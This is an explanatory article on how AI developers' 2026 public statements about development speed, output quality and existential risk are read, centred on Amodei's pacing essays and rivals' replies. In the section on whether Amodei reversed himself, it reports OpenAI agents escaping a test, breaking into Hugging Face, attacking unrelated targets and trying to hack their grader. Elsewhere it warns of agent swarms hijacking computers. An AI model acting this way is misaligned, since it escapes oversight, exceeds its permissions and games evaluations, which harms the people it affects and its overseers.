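# How AI developers' public statements on speed, output quality and existential risk are read

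## What do AI developers say in public about speed, quality and danger?

AI developers are companies that build and train artificial intelligence models. Frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest current level of general capability, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Their leaders and staff often speak publicly about how fast companies should develop and deploy AI, how good its output is, and existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Observers dispute what these statements mean, why companies make them and what they oblige anyone to do. Some of these disagreements are real, but others arise because one reader takes a statement as a forecast and another takes it as a promise, or because one is thinking of training a model and the other of selling it.

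### The three subjects

Statements about how much AI produces are easy to mistake for claims about its quality. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that AI models, which could hardly program at all four years earlier, were now "writing most of the code at major AI companies". Engineers at those companies may still spend their days repairing that code. Similarly, critics who call AI content slop (low-quality material, usually in bulk) do not deny that there is a lot of it.

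Not every danger that AI developers warn about is an existential risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Amodei warned most specifically of a swarm of misbehaving AI agents that might, within 6–12 months, take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would survive that catastrophe, but he expected the possible damage to grow from there. Developers' statements about danger also include reassurances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote of AI's risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

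Developers' public statements about speed, quality and danger are connected. Models' ability to write most of a company's code is a selling point to customers. In his September essay, Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a main reason for slowing down.

### Four stages at which a company can slow down

A company first trains a model by running a learning procedure over vast quantities of data. The opening phase, pretraining, gives the model its general abilities. The company's own staff can then use the model internally before the company releases it to customers or the public. Automating AI research, which means using models to build better models, is a kind of internal use, but it merits separate treatment because it feeds back into everything else. Amodei describes this automation as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they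 have for years. At the other end, which no company has reached, a model builds its successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same.

"Slow down" can refer to any of these. In November 2026, Amodei described steps at three of them, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, had paused model launches, and would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

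The lengths of these delays are a poor guide to their effects. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The six-week pretraining delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, pushed back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are forecasts, and the comparison is a little unfair because the delay happens once and the wait recurs. But the pretraining delay also has less effect because research continues during it. Other training can continue too. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining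 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later phases.

Pausing also differs from pacing. A pause stops a named activity for a time, whereas pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the same distinction, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei's November essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and also announced that Anthropic had held up its own pretraining. These statements are consistent because he was rejecting a halt to development as a whole and reporting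 a delay at one stage of it. News reports often don't specify the stage. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs had endorsed "a slower development pace", which could refer to any of the four stages.

### Five kinds of statement

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use sentences to do things as well as to describe them. Philosophers call these uses speech acts, and they separate the content of an utterance from its force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a person who says "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be predicting, commanding or threatening, with the same content but a different force in each case.

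Austin's student John Searle classified speech acts by their purpose. Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts* briefly defines the three classes that matter here: assertives commit the speaker to something being the case, directives are attempts to get the hearer to act, and commissives commit the speaker to a future action. For AI companies' statements, it helps to divide assertives into predictions and claims about the present or past, and commissives into conditional and unconditional commitments. Counting directives, that makes five kinds, and Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 contain all five between them.

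| Kind | Example | Essay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since about the summer | Amodei, September | Progress did not speed up |
| Prediction | In 6–12 months a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | Amodei, September | The time passes and no swarm could do it |
| Request | Governments should require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's first step | Amodei, September | Governments decline |
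| Conditional undertaking | "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Amodei, November | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, and carries on |
| Outright undertaking | "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" (giving outside evaluators employee-like access) | Amodei, September | Anthropic withholds the access |

The failures differ because the statements have what philosophers call different directions of fit. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the trolley doesn't match the detective's list, the list is wrong, but if it doesn't match the wife's list, the shopping is wrong. Assertions and predictions are like the detective's list, because they can turn out to be false. Requests and undertakings are like the wife's list, because they can go unmet but can't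 be false. Of the two, only an unmet undertaking is the speaker's fault.

A speaker can promise only what lies in the future and within the speaker's control. Altman cannot promise that Google will slow down, but he can ask it to, or say what OpenAI would do if it did. This is one reason why statements about the pace of the whole industry are so often requests or conditionals. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise; Austin classed this as an abuse of the act, not a failure to perform it. So a pledge may still bind a company even if the executive who made it was insincere.

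Real sentences are often harder to place than those in the table because small words such as "may" and "if" affect what they claim. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that a point where AI autonomously builds its successor "may be only 1–2 years away". If no AI has done so by January 2028, he will not have been wrong, because he said "may". The condition in "if we ever came to believe differently" is a belief held inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot observe directly.

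The boldest line of the September essay is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Grammatically, it asserts what ought to happen. People do use assertions to make requests, as when a passenger on a crowded train says "You're standing on my foot." But according to the encyclopedia, a speaker who reveals a hope has made a request only if the intention to ask is plain to the hearer. Amodei was making a request if "we" means the industry, but he was close to making a promise if it means Anthropic. Whether readers find hypocrisy depends on which meaning they assume.

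### Who speaks, and where

Some speech acts, such as naming a ship, work only if the speaker has the authority to perform them. With AI companies the speaker's authority is often unclear, partly because the same few people speak in so many places. Amodei publishes essays on a personal website. Altman gives interviews, and in September 2026 he suggested to Fortune that a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The press also reports what he tells his staff. According to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report, he told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. This is weaker than a conditional promise, because a company can stay open to slowing down indefinitely without doing it.

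Employees also make public statements as individuals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a request to the US government signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The organisers note that the signatories' comments are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views. The signature of Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, is therefore evidence of Zhao's own views but very weak evidence of what Meta will do.

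AI companies make their most formal statements in safety frameworks and investor filings. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Misleading statements in investor filings can bring legal penalties.

An executive's essay has some standing, but less than either. A chief executive can generally speak for the company, so when Amodei writes that Anthropic "is unilaterally committing" to something, readers may fairly take it as Anthropic's word. But he switches between "I" and "we". In November he used "I" when calling a pause infeasible and "we" when saying who would stop if that view changed. He also conceded that Anthropic's recent steps were not yet formal when he described them as ones "which we hope to formalize over time". An auditor can check conduct against a written policy, and anyone can compare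 the policy with its earlier versions, but Anthropic could drop the experimental 14-day wait without amending anything. An ordinary promise also has a recipient who can release the promiser from it, but when a company makes a pledge to the public, it is hard to say who could grant or refuse that release.

### Two statements of 2023

Two public statements made about ten weeks apart in spring 2023 show how much it matters what kind of act a statement is. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that campaigns for more regulation of AI. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did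 not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter was a request about the speed of one stage of AI development, training. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The letter quoted this and responded, "That point is now." OpenAI had given no date and made no commitment, so it broke no promise by carrying on. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and no general pause followed. Amodei has since given a reason to think a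 pause was premature. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The second was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May. It is a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and two co-founders of xAI. The organisers remarked on Meta's absence in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

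Here the signatories asserted a priority, but they named nobody who should act, no date and no measure of success. They promised nothing, so no signatory's conduct could break the statement, though an opponent could try to show it was false by arguing that the risk is negligible. A lab head could sign it and start a larger training run the same day without inconsistency, especially one who believed that the best protection against reckless developers was a careful developer in the lead. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, not to extract promises. The signatures had some value for that purpose, because a lab head who has signed cannot easily dismiss the risk as fantasy later.

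### Three sentences from one company

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* under the names of Altman, its president Greg Brockman "and OpenAI", so the statement is the company's as well as theirs. The post touches on speed, quality and danger.

On speed, Altman and Brockman wrote, "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI." This is a claim about what should happen, so OpenAI cannot break it as it could a promise, though a permanent halt would show that the company had changed its mind. Their post proposed a limit on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They expect that limit to rise, and developers might approach it quickly or slowly. Some of the coverage fits badly with the sentence quoted above. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing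 Too Fast*, took the post as a complaint about speed.

On output, they wrote that AI "is already accelerating scientific discovery". Evidence can test this assertion too, since it would be false if scientists were finding things out no faster with AI than without it. The claim is easy to meet because they gave no rate and referred to AI in general, not just their own. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, therefore supports the claim even though it came from Anthropic's model.

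On danger, Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. A permanent loss of that control counts as an existential risk even if no one dies. They word the statement as a preference, but in the next sentence they call it "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Taken at their word, they have promised that OpenAI will not build superintelligence if the only way to do so surrenders control. The clearest breach would be to build it and lose control, but detecting the breach at that point would help little. Judging compliance earlier requires a threshold, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Stephen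 Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the whole proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes slightly too far, because Altman and Brockman did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab that lost that ability and trained a stronger model anyway would be acting against the principle. But the lab would be the first to know that its monitoring had failed, and outsiders might not find out at all.

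## What did the 2026 calls to slow down ask for?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that nobody could slow AI development much. By the end of November he had written two more essays on policy, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed a joint statement, rival chief executives had replied, and his company had put off training its next model. Most of these texts asked for something narrower than a slowdown, though news reports often described them as calls to slow down.

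### Rules for releasing models

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, "more for his remedies than his warnings". The remedies on speed were modest. Amodei called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" fundamentally untenable. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to make them stop.

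He did see a path to "a slight moderation". Democracies could hold authoritarian states back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, then "spend" some of the lead on building AI more carefully. A common legal framework would govern the race between companies within democracies. He also accepted that much stronger action might one day be justified, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone had in January.

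By June Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to those four risks and guard it against political favouritism.

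This was a large request, but it applied only to releasing models. A company that failed the tests could not sell its model, but the proposal would not have stopped it from using the model internally to build a stronger one. Even failing the test for automated research led only to a ban on deployment. Amodei wrote that AI might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not propose those measures yet, writing, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

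### An option to slow down

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, its name for fully automated AI research. The company did not regard this outcome as inevitable. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's internal research institute, thought the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A slowdown or pause would give society time to adapt and researchers more time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Clark and Favaro also said the option would be hard to use, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who carried on in secret while others paused might take the lead.

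The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn covered the piece in 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, with a headline about an "AI giant" calling for a global pause in AI development. The article also quotes the sentence about the option to pause, so a reader who got that far could see that the piece was asking for the ability to pause, not for a pause itself.

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also sought an option to slow down. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The effort would have to produce those tools, and somebody would then have to decide to use them, so granting the request would not by itself delay any model.

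The signatories wrote in the preamble that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Amodei could sign this without contradicting his January essay. He had argued there that a slowdown was hopeless partly because there was no way to enforce it, and the signatories were asking governments to help build an enforcement mechanism.

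Some signatories wanted more, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. When more than a thousand employees of competing companies have to agree on a text, it will usually ask for less than its keenest supporters want.

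Reporters soon confused asking for the tools to slow down with asking for a slowdown. In September, Wheatley wrote in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that Amodei had "once again" called on the industry to slow down. Neither of his earlier essays that year had done so, and the January one had argued the opposite. Berkowitz wrote that Elon Musk had stayed out of "previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown", a description that fits the July statement only loosely. (Musk had signed the pause letter of 2023.) A reader who thinks the July signatories called for a slowdown will find them hypocritical for going back to work on the next model, although they had asked only that governments make a joint slowdown possible.

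### The three steps of September

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out a three-step plan and added, "Progress will still seem fast."

The first is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside body, such as the non-profit evaluator METR, ongoing access similar to its own employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic already published model documentation and risk reports running to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

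Evaluators are in the plan to let outsiders verify later promises about speed, not to slow development themselves. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about enforcement. Amodei's call for governments to make evaluators' access compulsory only partly answers him, since a law could require a company to admit evaluators without punishing it for what they find. But verification needs less power, because an evaluator who can see the evidence and publish a conclusion can expose a broken promise without being able to fine anyone.

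The second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the first step in the plan that would require anyone to slow down, and Anthropic cannot take it alone. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and chatbot subscribers did bring an antitrust suit within a week. In the published version of his critique, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asked whether the industry should be setting its own limits at all. Amodei's plan leaves fairly open how companies and governments would divide the work.

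The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's, "to the extent this is possible". By November, Amodei was welcoming White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help governments learn about accidents, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch. It proposed the second to competitors and governments, and the third to governments alone. Anthropic could have fully kept its promise while training models as fast as before, even though the essay's boldest sentence is about slowing down.

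### What the rivals agreed to

Three rival leaders replied on X within nine hours of the essay's publication. Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, replied first. He quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right," but did not say which of the three steps he meant or whether his own company would take any of them.

Altman's reply, which Wheatley reproduces, was the most specific. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He wrote that "we will do the same" about embedded evaluators with employee-like access. This is a real commitment to do something within OpenAI's control, though he gave no date and named no evaluator. He did not mention common limits among companies or coordination with China.

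Google DeepMind's Hassabis replied last. According to Berkowitz, he wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. Those details include how much to slow down, who decides and who checks, so a company could endorse the direction while rejecting every concrete version of the plan.

| Leader | Endorsed | Undertook | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
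| Musk | The essay in general | Nothing | All three steps |
| Altman | Pacing, and embedded evaluators | To admit embedded evaluators | A date, common limits, coordination with China |
| Hassabis | The essay's direction | Nothing | Which details he accepted |

None of the three said that his company would delay any training or release. Berkowitz's headline nevertheless described the chief executives as hitting the brakes, and he concluded that Saturday might go down as the day "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves". Two of the four companies had vowed to admit inspectors. Berkowitz had cautioned earlier in the article that it remained to be seen whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant and would follow through.

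The same night, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Whether or not he was right about their motives, his challenge identified a gap in the September plan, which called for slower progress but did not require anyone to slow down.

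### The measures of November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, partly closed that gap. It proposes legislation and lists what Anthropic was doing on its own.

The most concrete measure was Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next generation of models. The company moved the start from November to January, mainly because it had decided that its alignment and the protection of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) were not yet good enough for those models. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. Lotz reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The title of StanislavKrym's post describes pretraining as "paused", but Amodei's word, "delayed", is more accurate because Anthropic was starting later than planned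 rather than interrupting work in progress.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from misuse of those models but does not by itself slow the growth of capabilities, because Anthropic's staff can still use models that customers cannot buy. The 14-day wait targets that internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

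The company is also moving staff. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought readers had paid too much attention to the delay and too little to the transfer of "a significant number of researchers" from capabilities to alignment and safety. He has a point, because the delay ends in January but the researchers may stay on their new teams, and capabilities research loses their work for as long as they do.

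The proposals for legislation rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. They include legal waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has set itself. Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm and said that complying with the new law should not shield a company that had failed to take reasonable care.

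| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks | Under way | Anthropic may extend it |
| General release of new frontier models paused | In force | Anthropic judges its misuse filters good enough |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Promised as an experiment | Anthropic may lengthen it or drop it |
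| Researchers moved to alignment and safety | Under way | Anthropic may move them back |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun, as promised in September | Anthropic withdraws the access |
| Legal waiting periods of 60 to 90 days | Requested of legislators | Legislators pass or reject them |

Anthropic therefore partly met Sacks's dare by slowing some of its own work before any law required it to, which no company had committed to do in September. Forecasters estimate that the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by days. Anthropic also decides when every voluntary measure in the table ends. The longest waits, in the last row, depend on legislators.

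Amodei's January argument implies that a company that delays alone loses part of its lead and gives the world little extra time, because others will build powerful AI nearly as fast. It is therefore puzzling that he would act alone. His answer in November was what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals feel pressure to copy it. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he wrote, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman's reply in September is some evidence for the theory, since he promised to copy the embedded evaluators about two and a half hours after the essay appeared. It is weaker evidence that rivals would copy a training delay, because a delay could make a company lose its place in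 the race, while admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy.

Amodei acknowledged "a real tension" here, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. He says Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also noted that Amodei concedes the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in first place. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little further than it has and still influence its rivals.

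### Pausing and pacing

In November, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause in AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Pacing was supposed to avoid these objections. In September, he defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had.

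Others define pacing differently. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines it as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when society can cope and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm its institutions. He compares this to flattening the curve of an epidemic. He thinks a pause would be a blunder because developers would have to resume later from a worse position. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

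The same company can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If a developer finishes its safety work in a fortnight, satisfies its evaluators and then trains a much stronger model, it has paced itself in Amodei's sense, because it took the time it needed. It has hardly done so in Lifland and colleagues' sense, because the stronger model arrived almost as early as it would have anyway. Leicht would want to know whether hospitals, courts and power companies were ready for the model. In mid-November he complained about the term "pacing" that "no one knows what that means", and that its supporters and opponents were therefore arguing about different policies. Amodei's essay twelve days later gave lengths for waiting periods but no limit on how fast capabilities may grow.

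Whether pacing amounts to pausing also depends on how hard the safety work is. Amodei's condition would produce a series of short waits if alignment takes months, but a company that kept to it would have to stop for many years if alignment takes that long. Lifland expects something closer to many years. He and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

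By Amodei's own figures, a slowdown among democracies alone might be too short. In September he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6–12 months. On those numbers, companies in the democracies would rarely gain more than a year even if they used up their entire lead, which is the low end of his range. Any further delay would require an agreement with China or measures that hold China back.

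Lifland and colleagues point out that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American models and methods. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy, so a month's delay need not shorten the American lead by a full month. Better security for model weights, which is one purpose of Anthropic's delay, also helps protect the lead, as do the export controls that Amodei has supported all year. But nobody has shown that these effects add up to a year or more, and Lifland, who accepts them, still thinks that international coordination is likely to be necessary.

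### Did Amodei reverse himself?

Ball called the September essay "a real reversal". Amodei did change his position on slowing AI development, but he rejected stopping it in January, September and November. In January he described "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI as untenable. In November he wrote that he continued to think "stopping or pausing" infeasible. He had held that view all along, but he no longer included substantial slowing in what he ruled out.

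His consistency is hard to defend by arguing that he never asked for *substantial* slowing. He had allowed for "a slight moderation" in January and promised in September that progress would still seem fast, but in January he also thought that powerful AI might be as little as one or two years away. Adding "an extra year or two" could double that wait, which few people would call slight.

His reasoning changed less than his conclusion. In both essays he expected China to keep going if the democracies slowed down. In January he used this to argue against slowing down, and in September he treated it as a limit on how much they could slow down. He also wrote in both that the democracies could use their lead to take more care. In January he mentioned this near the end, after dismissing larger slowdowns, and in September he made it his main proposal and asked companies to organise it.

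Amodei could reasonably change his mind if the facts changed, and in January he had said what kind of fact would persuade him. In September he offered two. The first was the acceleration since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's role in building AI. METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic supports him on the speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution. But METR measured against a period that ended in October 2025, so some of the acceleration probably came before the January essay. Amodei also knew about the mechanism in January, when he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work and that the feedback loop was "gathering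 steam month by month". He already expected this danger then, and still thought a substantial slowdown was untenable.

The second fact, which was new, was that in July AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident was much closer to the "imminent, concrete danger" of the January essay than any trend line was. Amodei noted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. The incident gives him a good reason to want a slowdown more than he did in January. It explains less well why he came to think one was feasible, since Chinese developers had as much reason to keep going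 in September as in January.

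## How are statements about the quality of AI output read?

Amodei's essays are about what AI may soon be able to do. Company leaders also make claims about the quality of its everyday output, and the public argument over those claims now centers on the word "slop".

### What people mean by slop

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and later the food waste that farmers give to pigs. The programmer Simon Willison helped spread the newer sense in May 2024, when he argued on his blog that "slop" should become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. He applied it only to material that someone generates without thought and pushes on people who didn't ask for it. By the end of 2025 the word was so common that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year, as Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI* recalls.

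Critics use it for at least three faults, the most obvious of which is error. A writer at 404 Media cites Google's AI search summaries, which once recommended pizza with glue, and PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) mentions a British police chief who resigned over a mistake by Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

Blandness is a fault even in a text without errors. *The Shape of Enshittification* (Levesque, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind gave each of 10,272 writing prompts to a human author and five AI models. From the structure of the stories, such as how the plot moves and where the conflict falls, they could tell human work from AI work nearly 93% of the time. Levesque calls this the shape of slop. The experiment shows that the models' stories differ from human ones, but not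 that they are worse. Detective novels have a recognisable structure too, and such sameness becomes a fault when a reader keeps encountering it.

The volume of AI output is a separate complaint from its quality. The 404 Media writer objects less to any single item than to having to wonder whether each one is AI-generated, and writes that "my brain has become the AI police".

Each fault needs a different remedy. Better fact-checking does not reduce the amount of AI output in a feed, and a correct, well-written summary may still be the fortieth that its reader has received that day. Kotaku's *Microsoft Tells Piggies To Stop Calling It AI Slop* adds that some people consider anything slop once a machine has interrupted or supplemented human creativity, however polished the result. Better quality could not answer their objection, which is to the machine's involvement.

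### Nadella on slop and social permission

On 29 December 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on his personal blog that "we need to get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication" and find a new balance in how people understand one another's minds, now that they have "cognitive amplifier tools". Kotaku's writer quoted the whole sentence, was not sure what it meant, and suspected that Nadella might not be either.

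Nadella did not ask anyone to stop using the word "slop", although Kotaku reported in its headline that he did, and Techdirt's *Microsoft CEO Laments Criticism Of "AI Slop"* describes his post as a demand to do so. The headlines are not wholly unfair, since people who want to get beyond an argument are usually not winning it, as GamesRadar+'s *Microsoft CEO resorts to blogging in defense of AI* joked at once. Within days "Microslop" was trending, which Windows Central's *"Microslop" trends on social media* attributed to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something spreads it further.

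Nadella was franker in other parts of the post, which got less attention. In the opening lines on sn scratchpad, he wrote that people were starting to tell "spectacle" from "substance". According to The Decoder, he also wrote of models' "jagged edges", their unpredictable mix of abilities and failures, and expected developers to work around these by building systems that coordinate several models.

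Three weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Nadella said that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn scarce energy into tokens, the fragments of text that models process, if those tokens are not improving health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He named no date and no amount of improvement, so it would be hard to show him wrong. But the prediction is awkward for a seller of AI to make, because it gives critics a standard to hold the industry to. In September, he was still returning to the theme, saying that everyday people want to see AI's benefits, as Endicott (2026) reported in *I think we are way too self-obsessed*. His remarks suggest that he did not think the industry had already met his condition.

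### A doom loop in the office

By then one of Nadella's executives had complained about slop. On 31 August 2026 Ryan Roslansky, who runs LinkedIn and oversees Office and Copilot, wrote on LinkedIn about a document someone had sent him. Tbreak quotes him as saying that he read it, realised it was all AI, had his own AI summarise it and got nothing that added to the idea. He called this "a doom loop".

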